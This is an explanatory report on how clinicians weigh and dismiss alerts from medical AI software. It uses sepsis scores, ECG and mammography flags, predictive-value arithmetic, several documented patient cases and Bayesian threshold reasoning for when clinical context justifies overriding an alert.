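# How clinicians dismiss AI alerts on the basis of clinical context

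## What an AI alert is and what it means to dismiss one

Artificial intelligence (AI) alerts in medicine are notices from software that a scan, a heart tracing or a patient's record may show something that needs action. Hospitals and screening programmes use them to catch disease earlier or to catch disease that a busy clinician might miss. The software seldom triggers treatment by itself. A clinician considers the alert along with everything else known about the patient and decides what to do. The US health-quality agency AHRQ describes the clinician as "the final filter". A dismissal, or override, is a decision not to act on an alert after seeing it.

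Computer alerts are older than AI, and many still follow fixed rules. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes one for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that appears when at least three of five measurements, including temperature and heart rate, fall outside set limits. A doctor can check such a rule against ordinary medical knowledge. The neural networks behind most image-reading software typically give no reasons, which makes it much harder to judge whether to veto them, according to a Knowable Magazine article on radiologists and AI. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, separate bedside monitor alarms from software alerts because the alarms come from a device measuring the patient (or from a fault in the device) and call for different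 responses.

### Three kinds of alert

In breast screening, an AI alert can be a mark on an image. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a program named Transpara in a German screening unit. Transpara highlights suspicious regions of a mammogram and scores each from 1 to 100. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10, and any region scoring 60 or above gives the examination a 10. In one 69-year-old woman's mammogram, Transpara gave a region a score of 64. The region was an invasive cancer that neither of the two radiologists who first read the mammogram had picked out.

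A flag on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, works less directly. The EchoNext model checks ECGs for signs of structural heart disease, meaning faults in the heart's valves, walls or chambers. Its developers trained it on more than a million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) from over 230,000 patients, according to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. An ECG is cheap and nearly every hospital patient has one, whereas an echocardiogram costs more and is harder to get, so the flag is used to select patients for the scan. A clinician acts on the flag by ordering an echocardiogram, which can show whether the patient has structural heart disease. If the clinician dismisses the flag, that question remains unanswered.

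The third kind is a risk score that software computes from the patient's record. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many hospitals, has one for sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, where a score of 6 brought up an advisory on the doctor's screen. The advisory appeared in 7,183 visits, or 4.9%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half the time the alert came no earlier than the sepsis did. Unlike a mark on an image, a score doesn't show the doctor a particular spot to look at again.

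### From the software to a decision

Alerts take different forms, and who gets an alert matters at least as much as its form. In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) found pop-ups that block the screen until someone responds, dashboards that staff consult when they wish, ranked lists of patients, links to a ready-made set of orders, and messages that summon a team.

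The simplest path has one reader, a clinician who interprets a test and decides what it shows. For example, a patient has a chest CT scan, the software flags a possible clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism), and a radiologist reads the scan and writes the report. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studies this arrangement over five years of routine practice. If the radiologist rejects the flag and leaves it out of the report, the treating doctor has no way of knowing about it.

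Breast screening in many countries uses double reading, in which two readers interpret each examination, usually independently. In the German unit, two radiologists rated each mammogram without seeing the AI result. An examination went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist rated it suspicious or if the Transpara software gave it a score of 10. If only the software had flagged it, both radiologists had already judged it negative. At the meeting, two readers and a programme director, who could now see the AI marks, decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Lehnen and colleagues report that the software gave a score of 10 to 1,223 of 15,356 examinations. The meeting recalled 424 of those women and dismissed the other 799 flags.

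*Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes the sepsis alerts used on hospital wards at Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana. The model sorts patients into four risk levels, and only the top two trigger alerts. The nurse then gets a form with three questions, in this order: whether the symptoms suggest infection, whether at least two of a list of signs are present, and whether an organ is failing for some reason other than a chronic condition. If all three answers are yes, the form opens a protocol that lets the nurse order a blood test, increase monitoring and start a timer the whole team can see. If any answer is no, the system suppresses further alerts for 24 hours.

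The doctor gets a separate alert while entering orders or notes, and can dismiss it for one of four reasons: the patient does not clinically have sepsis, treatment is already adequate, the patient is receiving comfort care only, or the doctor is only reviewing the chart. Either of the first two reasons silences the alert for 24 hours. Chart review silences it for that clinician alone, so a doctor who selects "no sepsis" presumably silences it for colleagues too during those 24 hours.

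Some hospitals use the alert to summon a team. Amusa and colleagues cite a surgical intensive care unit where a sepsis alert let the nurse page a resident doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside together. Time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6, though the comparison was small and had no concurrent control group. In other hospitals, the nurse decides whether to pass the alert on to a physician. Nurses in San Diego passed on about 55% of alerts from the COMPOSER sepsis system, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, so they made the final decision on the rest. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of such systems, finds that studies deal inconsistently with who receives the alert and what prompts escalation.

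### Dismissed, unanswered, lost or never seen

A clinician dismisses an alert only if they see it and decide not to follow it. Published counts often use a looser definition. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a review of 22 earlier reviews, uses "override" to cover non-response and limited response as well as dismissal, because the literature mixes them.

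The acceptance rate for AI alerts can depend a good deal on whether it counts every alert triggered or only those that clinicians saw. A German screening programme used AI with a "safety net", a prompt for the radiologist to look again. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the safety net was triggered for 3,959 examinations, and that radiologists saw it in 2,233 and accepted it in 1,077. Radiologists therefore saw but did not accept 1,156 prompts, and another 1,726 never appeared on a screen. Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts they saw. The acceptance rate for all triggered prompts was only 27%, but that is a misleading measure of the radiologists' judgement because it includes prompts they never saw.

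An alert is unanswered when it appears on the screen but nobody makes a decision about it. Of 237 Ochsner patients with three "yes" answers on the nurse's form, 6 had a screening that nobody completed. In 3 more cases, the user filled in the answers but never submitted them. Fixler and colleagues counted these 3 as negative, although an unsubmitted form does not really show that the user judged the patient to be well.

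A lost message is an alert that never reaches the person who could act on it. The COMPOSER team chose nurses as recipients partly because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. An alert can also be lost when one person has to pass it to another. In the Qatar hospitals, the alert goes to a nurse, who informs the physician, who then records whether sepsis is "ruled out". If the nurse's message doesn't get through, the alert is lost, and the physician hasn't dismissed it.

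Radiologists also miss some findings entirely. In a study presented at a European Society of Radiology session, researchers ran AI on the earlier mammograms of 400 women with breast cancer. In 158 of them, the software marked the site of the later cancer on the previous year's images, which a radiologist had read as negative. Those radiologists had no AI alert, so the result suggests what software might have flagged but doesn't show whether anyone would have acted on the flag.

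### Rightful and wrongful dismissals

A dismissal is wrongful only when the alert was correct and called for action. At Ochsner, staff did not start the treatment protocol for 192 of the 237 patients, but 182 of those were already getting appropriate care. Many other alerts are wrong or trivial. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a US patient-safety site, says clinicians should ignore most alerts from medication-ordering systems. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* also says overrides are often justified, but notes that some have preceded serious harm, including deaths.

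A dismissal is "wrongful" in this sense if the alert turned out to be correct, even if a careful clinician had good reasons for dismissing it. Whether those reasons were good enough at the time has to be assessed separately.

It is often unclear for months whether dismissing an alert was right, because only the alerts that clinicians act on lead to further tests. In breast screening, a woman who is recalled gets more imaging and, if needed, a biopsy, while a woman who is not recalled waits for her next screening, which in Germany is two years later. Lehnen and colleagues counted every examination without further work-up as negative, so a cancer behind one of the 799 rejected flags would not show in their figures. This is also why the two readers and the AI together have 100% sensitivity in that study, since the only cancers counted are those that the process found. Researchers can find some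 missed cancers by checking later records. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, for example, links screening records to the California Cancer Registry to find cancers diagnosed within a year of screening. An interval cancer, which is one found after a negative screening and before the next is due, may be the first sign that a dismissal was wrong.

Even a later test can be hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* looked at follow-up scans of patients for whom the radiologist had rejected an AI flag for a lung clot, and the same disagreement did not recur in any of them. But clots form and dissolve, so a second scan cannot fully settle who was right about the first. Isleyen and Bulut (2026) make a similar point about heart disease in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*. In the study they discuss, the typical gap between ECG and echocardiogram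 was two days, but the design allowed up to a year, and an echocardiogram done many months later may show disease that developed after the ECG.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that where one exists, whether the patient gets it depends on what the radiologist recommended. For their experiment, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, they instead used the pooled opinion of five senior specialists as the standard.

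### Why most alerts for a rare disease are false

Four quantities describe how an alert performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it leaves alone. Prevalence is the share of all those tested who have the disease. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who turn out to have it, and it depends on the other three:

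PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to 10,000 patients and an imaginary program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Only the prevalence changes from row to row.

| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Correct alerts | Missed cases | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3.5% |
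| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 450 | 66.7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 94.7% |

At a prevalence of 1%, 9,900 of 10,000 people are healthy. A 5% error rate among them produces 495 false alerts, more than five times the 90 correct ones. The program is no worse than in the bottom row, but it is used on far more healthy people.

Real screening data show the same thing. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the AI had a specificity of 97.5% and a PPV of 17.5%. But in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, where half of the 758 examinations came from women with cancer, an AI with a specificity of 96% had a PPV of 95%. In the population-wide data, the first radiologist to read each mammogram had a similarly low PPV of 18.7%.

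PPV also depends on what counts as a correct alert. For the Epic sepsis score, it was 7.6% when sepsis had to occur within a six-hour window, but about 31% of visits with an alert (2,253 of 7,183) involved sepsis. A doctor and a manager could therefore look at the same records and disagree about how often the alerts were right.

A reader who rejected every alert in the top row of the table would be right more than 96% of the time but would miss every patient the software had found. A high rate of correct dismissals is therefore weak evidence that a reader is dismissing alerts safely.

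Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' responses to alerts, caused by the number of alerts and by false alarms. PSNet describes a teenager who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". However, alert fatigue is mentioned more often than it is measured. Only one of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined had a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline. They also suggest that real fatigue should increase overrides of all types of alert, so if clinicians mostly reject one type, misjudgement or poor design of that alert is a likelier explanation.

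### Clinical context, and two opposite errors

Clinical context is everything known about the patient besides the flagged finding, including age, symptoms, medical history, earlier tests, vital signs, blood results and the reason for the examination. Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, adds the patient's social circumstances, preferences and daily functioning. Colleagues' opinions also count, although they may be based on the same facts the clinician already has.

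How much clinical context an AI system receives depends on the type of system. The chest X-ray model in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment used only the image, while radiologists normally also have the referring doctor's reasons, vital signs and laboratory results. Such records are hard to obtain for training AI because of logistics and privacy. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* notes that EchoNext uses the ECG tracing plus age and sex. Sepsis models receive far more information; Sepsis Watch, at Duke University, used 86 variables from the patient record, according to Amusa and colleagues. These systems generally don't receive information about how a patient looks or what the patient has told a nurse unless someone has typed it in.

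"The software doesn't know the context" is a better reason to dismiss a mark on an X-ray than to dismiss a sepsis score. A doctor who rejects the score because temperature and blood pressure look normal may be double-counting readings that the score already includes. Agarwal and colleagues call the failure to allow for this kind of overlap "signal dependence neglect."

They also define two errors. Automation bias is giving the AI's information too much weight relative to one's own, so that the reader follows the AI when other evidence should have prevailed. Automation neglect is giving the AI's information less weight than its accuracy warrants. A single dismissal isn't enough to identify either error, since a reader who underrates the software will still be right whenever the software is wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer interviewed by Knowable Magazine, suggests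 tracking agreement over time. If a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate, she thinks someone should talk to that radiologist. Tracking would catch extreme rates of agreement, but it would miss a radiologist who accepts 95 results and rejects the wrong five.

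## Case reports: warning signs set aside by one clinician after another

Accounts of single patients sometimes explain why a clinician set aside a particular warning, because somebody has reviewed the records or questioned the people involved. Rates of agreement with an AI tool can't explain this. Four cases are documented well enough to follow step by step, although the warning came from a different source in each. Doctors in New York discounted an abnormal ECG and blood test, and an AI flag then brought the patient back. Staff in San Francisco passed over alerts that followed fixed rules. An English inquest looked into a finding that a radiologist saw for himself but left out of his report. The Nevada case is the only one in which a clinician refused to do what an AI flag called for, and he was probably right to refuse.

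### A heart patient sent home with asthma treatment

In February 2025 Louie Quiros, a 45-year-old caregiver and security guard, went to an emergency department in Queens, New York, after four days of worsening breathlessness. The hospital's own account, *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance* (NewYork-Presbyterian), mentions a cough that brought up phlegm and recent exposure to wildfire smoke. A New York Times story, *Doctors thought it was asthma. A.I. flagged a serious heart problem* (Kolata, 2026), reports that he had been coughing up blood, a more alarming symptom.

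His heart was beating fast, and a blood test showed a mildly raised marker of cardiac injury. His ECG was also abnormal. It gave no clear diagnosis but raised the possibility of coronary heart disease, which is rare at 45 and turned out not to be his problem. But his oxygen level, chest X-ray and other laboratory tests were normal. The doctors gave him steroids and a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways. His symptoms improved, and they sent him home with asthma medicine and an inhaler.

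The smoke made asthma plausible, and the improvement after treatment probably made it seem more likely. Neither explains a raised cardiac marker or an abnormal ECG. The doctors may also have discounted the ECG more easily because the disease it suggested was unlikely in a man of his age. But an ECG can suggest the wrong heart disease in a patient who has a different one.

The hospital was running EchoNext on its patients' ECGs as part of a trial. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led its development, told Kolata that the program reads an ECG within ten minutes of the recording. It rated Quiros as high risk, and the trial team called him back a week later for an echocardiogram. His heart was pumping out about 10% of its blood with each beat, compared with more than half in a healthy heart, and one of its valves was leaking. Genetic testing then found a rare variant that can cause heart failure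 and sudden death. He got worse despite medication and needed a temporary mechanical pump. He had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis.

The emergency doctors set aside the warning signs, and the trial team acted on the AI flag. Neither account suggests that anyone dismissed the flag. The accounts also do not establish how many people discounted the ECG, who read it in the emergency department, in what order, or whether a cardiologist looked at it before Quiros went home. The case is therefore weak evidence about readers who rely on one another, but better evidence that clinicians can accept a harmless explanation despite two abnormal test results.

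### The dispute over whether the case needed AI

Elias and his colleagues published the case in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, and it soon drew criticism. Prasad, in *AI will beat your doctor*, accepts that AI already diagnoses better than many doctors do, but he argues that this patient didn't need AI. Quiros was a breathless smoker with a raised cardiac marker and an abnormal ECG, and Prasad argues that most doctors would give such a patient a full cardiac work-up, including an echocardiogram. He considers Quiros's care borderline malpractice.

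Prasad also criticises the published report for omitting the marker's name and value. He is almost sure it was troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The value matters because a doctor could more easily explain away a result just above the normal limit than a very high one. Prasad suspects that the clinical notes left out visible signs of heart failure, such as swollen neck veins, but he offers no evidence for this.

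Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, takes a middle position. She told Kolata that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for an echocardiogram, but that clinicians in a busy emergency department can easily overlook such an ECG.

Elias replies that many ECGs are abnormal, and that scanning every patient with an abnormal one would "probably bankrupt health care". He adds that nobody would expect such severe heart failure in an otherwise healthy 45-year-old with mild breathlessness.

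This is a good argument against scanning everyone with an abnormal ECG, but Prasad has in mind only those who also have breathlessness and a raised cardiac marker, and there must be far fewer of them. Elias's description of the patient leaves out the marker, the finding that most weakens the asthma explanation.

Elias has a stronger case on how to choose among abnormal ECGs in general. NewYork-Presbyterian reports that investigators ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, and the program rated about 9% of them as high risk. Roughly half of those patients then had the scan, and nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease. The proportion may be lower among those who weren't scanned, because doctors tend to order scans for people who already seem ill. Even so, a flag that is right nearly that often is a much better reason for a scan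 than an abnormal ECG alone.

The two sides are largely compatible. The flag could have helped Quiros because his earlier care fell short, and Prasad himself says he is glad the AI was there. It is harder to know whether the flag saved his life. Without the flag, a man with a heart that weak might have come back to hospital within days or died at home. Elias also has a financial interest in the answer. He founded Pathway Labs, the company that sells EchoNext, and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in it, so the hospital's account isn't independent.

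### An antibiotic overdose that passed three checks

The San Francisco case is the 38-fold overdose in which colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". AI played no part in it; the alerts came from ordinary rules in the hospital's electronic record system. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. In an interview with UCSF (2015), he said the error happened in 2013 in "a completely wired environment".

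The patient was a teenager with a rare genetic disease who should have received one 160 mg tablet of an antibiotic. A review of the book, *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains how one tablet became 38½. A pharmacist told the resident (a doctor in training) to change her original order so that the dose would come to 160 mg. She typed in 160. The system, however, kept the unit from the earlier order, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It therefore read the new order as 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed. Since one tablet contained 160 mg, the number of tablets roughly equalled his weight in kilograms. (EyeWorld blames the pharmacist for the wrong unit, but the review traces the order in more detail.)

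A pop-up alert appeared when the resident entered the overdose, as EyeWorld also reports, but the resident carried on. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) reports that clinicians there often overrode alerts because there were so many, and the system didn't distinguish serious errors from small inaccuracies. The advice to ignore alerts was reasonable for alerts in general, but it gave the resident no information about this one.

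The hospital had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that no order could go straight from a doctor to a nurse, and that a pharmacist had to sign off every order for a child. The pharmacist approved this one. The Association of Health Care Journalists attributes this to people seeing what they expected to see, and the details of the order fit that explanation. The pharmacist had asked for 160, and the corrected order contained the number 160 but with the wrong unit.

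A robot then collected the tablets and sent them to the ward. According to the pharmacist's description on Rough Type, a blog that quotes the book, technicians then sorted the robot's packages by location and put them in a bin. They had no particular reason to question the number of tablets.

The nurse was in a different position because she could see the tablets, which filled half a cup. In The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), Wachter recalls later asking her what she had been thinking. She began to cry as she told him she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills". The review adds that she was a float nurse, who covers different wards, so she may not have known the usual doses on this one.

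The boy swallowed all the tablets. Staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling all over, according to MDedge. He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

Two opposite errors led to the overdose. The resident and the pharmacist gave the alerts too little weight. The nurse trusted the computer record too much, and followed it when the half-cup of tablets in her hand should have made her stop. Each approval also made the order look safer to the next person, although nobody had rechecked the dose, and this is a large part of why all three checks failed.

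The case is only partly comparable to AI alerts. Anyone who stopped to compare 38½ tablets with the usual single tablet would have seen the problem, but a doctor can't verify an EchoNext flag just by looking at the ECG again.

### A nurse who refused to give fluids

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives the account of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who had good reason to resist an AI flag. He was helping out in the emergency department and listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

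Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Patients on dialysis have failing kidneys and may be unable to get rid of a large volume of fluid. Hart warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the sepsis alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

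The story ends differently in an earlier account, Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), where the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened. In both accounts, she didn't get the large, fast dose in the protocol. Neither account reports whether she had sepsis or how she did afterwards. The hospital told Scientific American that it couldn't comment on a specific case.

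The flag may therefore have been correct. Hart rejected the standard treatment that the protocol attached to it, but he didn't claim that the woman was free of sepsis, and her blood pressure was a real emergency. Doctors at Ochsner Health choose from a set of reasons when they close a sepsis alert, and none of those reasons would fit a patient who may well have sepsis but needs a different treatment. If a hospital recorded Hart's refusal only as an override, anyone counting overrides later would assume he had judged the flag to be wrong.

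Hart's reason was also of a different kind from the wildfire smoke in New York. Smoke was another possible explanation for some of the symptoms, and the doctors there had to guess how many of them it accounted for. The catheter changed what the treatment would do to the patient, whatever the cause of her low blood pressure. A clinician can check for a catheter at the bedside in seconds. Its presence doesn't prove that the full dose would have harmed her, but it was a good reason to get a doctor's opinion before giving that dose.

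The people in this case also made their own judgments rather than simply adopting one another's. The charge nurse relied on the alert and the protocol, Hart relied on his examination, and the physician decided separately after hearing Hart's objection. If Hart had deferred to the charge nurse, the physician might not have heard about the catheter in time.

Nurses can also have good reason to discount a whole type of alert. Scientific American describes a trial of a chest-worn sensor called BioButton on a cancer ward at UC Davis Health in California. The sensor tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and hospital leaders told nurses it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the ward, objected that those measurements change late in this kind of stroke, after signs the sensor didn't measure, such as slurred speech, poor balance or difficulty waking the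 patient.

Beebe says the nurses noticed seriously ill patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year and said its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses had good reason to give the alerts little weight, because they already knew more about the danger than the sensor could measure. The emergency doctors in New York had no such advantage over EchoNext, which detects ECG patterns that doctors can miss.

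### A bowel finding left out of a report

The reasoning in Julie Kenny's case is much the same as in a dismissed alert, although the accounts of her death mention no software alert. Kenny, a 67-year-old businesswoman, went into hospital in Doncaster, England, on 8 February 2025 with abdominal pain. The hospital sent her CT scan to an outside company, Everlight Radiology, to be read. The radiologist saw "swirling of the mesentery", meaning that the tissue holding the bowel in place looked twisted, but he left this finding out of his report. Such a twist can block the bowel or cut off its blood supply.

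The radiologist told the inquest that clinicians had previously instructed him not to report swirling in every patient. According to Murphy in *Radiologist's report omission under investigation following patient death*, the sign was typically insignificant and could overcomplicate the reports surgeons use. He said he would have reported it if he had also seen secondary signs of trouble, but there were none on this scan.

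The doctors treating Kenny therefore never had the chance to weigh the finding. They diagnosed a gall bladder problem, according to the BBC News report *Kenny would have lived if treated earlier*. This was a less dangerous explanation for her pain. The pain got worse over the following days, but staff didn't record it consistently. A second scan on 15 February showed clear cause for concern, and surgeons operated the same day. She died about a week later without waking up.

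The coroner found missed opportunities at two stages. Kenny's treatment would have been different if the first report had mentioned the twisting, and better attention to her pain would probably have led to an earlier second scan. Davis-Smith's *Inquest finds there were 'missed opportunities'* reports that the coroner concluded Kenny would probably have survived if her doctors had known the full picture after the first scan.

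The instruction not to report every swirl was meant to reduce false alarms, but it depended on the same radiologist noticing the exceptions. AuntMinnieEurope's *Inquest finds teleradiologist missed twisted intestine on CT scan* reports that a consultant who later reviewed the first scan saw swirling and also a blocked blood vessel, a sign that the bowel was in the early stages of dying. If he was right, the first radiologist missed the secondary sign. Because the radiologist also didn't report the swirling, nobody else had a prompt to look for that sign.

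The general rule also fit Kenny poorly because of her medical history. Constable reports in *Businesswoman died after intestine twist*, for BBC News, that she had once had a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation that raises the risk of twisted organs. Swirling may be insignificant in most patients but still deserve a mention in someone with that history. It isn't clear whether the radiologist knew about the operation when he read the scan.

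He has since started reporting every swirl. He told the inquest that 99 in 100 may not be significant, but that finding even one or two that are would be worthwhile. This is a reasonable response to a death, but it brings back the problem the original instruction was meant to solve, because surgeons who read about many harmless swirls may start to overlook the significant ones. Radiologists could instead report the sign only in patients with a known risk, such as an earlier bypass, but they would need to receive the patient's history with the scan.

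### Hindsight and the cases that get published

Everyone who judged these cases afterwards knew how they had turned out. Prasad and Mehran both commented on Quiros's ECG after learning that his heart was failing. The consultant who saw a blocked vessel on Kenny's first scan was reviewing her care months later. He may well have been right, but he knew that something had gone wrong and where to look. A fairer test would be to mix such a scan in with routine ones and show them to radiologists who don't know the outcome. If most of them also missed the blocked vessel, that would suggest the first radiologist couldn't reasonably have been expected to see it at that stage.

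Hindsight also affects how people remember their own reasons. The nurse in San Francisco explained her reasons to Wachter after she knew that the tablets had nearly killed her patient, and the radiologist explained his to a court. Their explanations may be honest but tidier than their thinking at the time.

Publication adds a different bias, towards flags that proved right. Medical Economics reports that Pathway Labs has promoted Quiros's case as the first heart transplant attributable to AI-based disease detection. Kenyon, Pereyra Pietri and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Assists in the Early Identification of Cardiac Amyloidosis*, describe another success, at the Mayo Clinic. An AI tool found a high probability of amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, on a 69-year-old woman's ECG. A biopsy confirmed the disease, and she began treatment promptly. Such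 cases are easy to write up because the flag led directly to a test that confirmed it. A correctly dismissed flag usually leaves nothing to write about. When a clinician wrongly dismisses one, the patient may turn up months later at another hospital, where nobody knows about the flag.

None of the four main cases involves a correct AI flag that two or more readers rejected in turn. To document such a case, an investigator would need a record of the flag, each reader's decision and a later test confirming the disease. The later test is missing for the flags that the German breast-screening unit dismissed.

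A single case can show that a failure is possible. The overdose, for instance, shows that a dangerous order can get past a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse. But nobody can work out from it how often that happens without knowing how many dangerous orders the same three checks stopped. The EchoNext figures are also incomplete. If the program flagged about 9% of nearly 85,000 patients and only half of those had an echocardiogram, about 3,800 flagged patients went without one. Some of them presumably had serious heart disease, but NewYork-Presbyterian doesn't report how many, or whether their doctors had seen the flag and decided against the scan.

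## Theory: when context justifies dismissing an alert

A doctor who sees an EchoNext flag and decides against an echocardiogram has judged how likely the patient is to have heart disease, given the flag and everything else the doctor knows. The doctor has also judged, perhaps without noticing, how likely the disease would have to be to justify a scan. The dismissal is sound if the patient's probability falls below that threshold. A sound dismissal can still be wrongful, because some patients with a 1% chance of disease do have it.

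### Combining the alert with the context

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. For an alert, the rule is:

odds after the alert and the context = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the alert × likelihood ratio of the context given the alert

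The prior odds are the odds that the patient has the disease, as judged before the alert. A likelihood ratio is how often a piece of evidence turns up in people with the disease, divided by how often it turns up in people without it. The imaginary program described earlier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 5 = 18.

Reassuring context has a ratio below 1. If 20% of flagged patients with the disease have no symptoms, compared with 80% of flagged patients without it, the absence of symptoms has a ratio of 0.25. The comparison has to be among flagged patients because a fact that is reassuring in general may be less reassuring in these patients. For example, if software is good at finding a disease before it causes symptoms, many of the patients it correctly flags will have no symptoms.

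The table follows two patients who get the same alert and have the same benign context.

| Stage | Patient with a 2% prior | Patient with a 0.2% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 2% (odds 0.0204) | 0.2% (odds 0.0020) |
| After the alert (× 18) | 27% (odds 0.367) | 3.5% (odds 0.036) |
| After the benign context (× 0.25) | 8% (odds 0.092) | 0.9% (odds 0.009) |

If follow-up is worthwhile above 3%, the doctor should follow up the patient in the middle column and dismiss the alert for the other patient, even though the same reason for dismissal applies equally strongly to both.

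The rule also shows how strong the context would have to be. To bring the probability of disease below 3% for the patient with the 2% prior, the context would need a ratio of about 0.08, meaning it is about 12 times as common among flagged patients without the disease as among those with it. Few everyday facts about a patient are that reassuring. For the patient with the 0.2% prior, a ratio of 0.86 is enough, so almost any reassuring fact will do.

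All of the context counts, including the parts that point towards disease. In Louie Quiros's case, the wildfire smoke and the normal chest X-ray made heart disease less likely, while the raised cardiac marker made it more likely. If the reassuring facts together had a ratio of 0.25 and the marker had a ratio of 4 (both numbers are invented), they would cancel out, and the context would not weaken a flag.

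### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold such as 3% depends on how bad it is to miss the disease and how bad it is to do a needless test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the general method in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The derivation is short. Let p be the probability of disease. Let B be the benefit of following up a patient who has the disease, compared with doing nothing. Let H be the harm of following up a patient who doesn't have it, including cost, worry and any complications. Follow-up breaks even when the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

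p × B = (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = H ÷ (B + H) = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

A threshold of 3% therefore means that missing a case is about 32 times as bad as doing a needless test. A doctor who thinks it is only 9 times as bad has a threshold of 10%, and can consistently dismiss the alert for the patient at 8% even while agreeing with that estimate of the risk.

B is usually smaller than the full harm of the disease, because it covers only the benefit of acting now. If a tumour grows slowly and the next screening would catch it in time, B is small and the threshold is high. H depends on the next step. An echocardiogram is harmless, though expensive, while a biopsy is invasive, so a doctor should generally act on weaker evidence when the next step is a scan than when it is a biopsy.

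Some context changes the threshold but not the probability. The dialysis catheter in the Nevada case, for example, raised H. When a patient is receiving only comfort care, one of the dismissal reasons at Ochsner, B may be close to zero. The doctor can then dismiss a sepsis alert even if it is almost certainly correct.

The threshold also depends on the patient's values. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. Doubling that weight roughly doubles a low threshold, for example from 3% to 6%.

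They also give a different formula for cases where treatment is meant to prevent the disease itself, such as a recurrent blood clot. The threshold is then the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If a drug caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, it would be worth giving to patients whose risk of a clot was above 2.5%, assuming a bleed and a clot are equally bad. A similar calculation might suit software that forecasts an event rather than detecting an existing disease.

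Pauker and Kassirer's paper has two thresholds, because a doctor can often test before treating. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should do neither. Between the testing threshold and the higher test-treatment threshold, the doctor should test, and above both, treat without waiting for a test. An alert that comes with a fixed treatment protocol can hide this middle option. A patient with a moderate chance of sepsis might need a blood test and closer monitoring but not yet a large dose of fluid.

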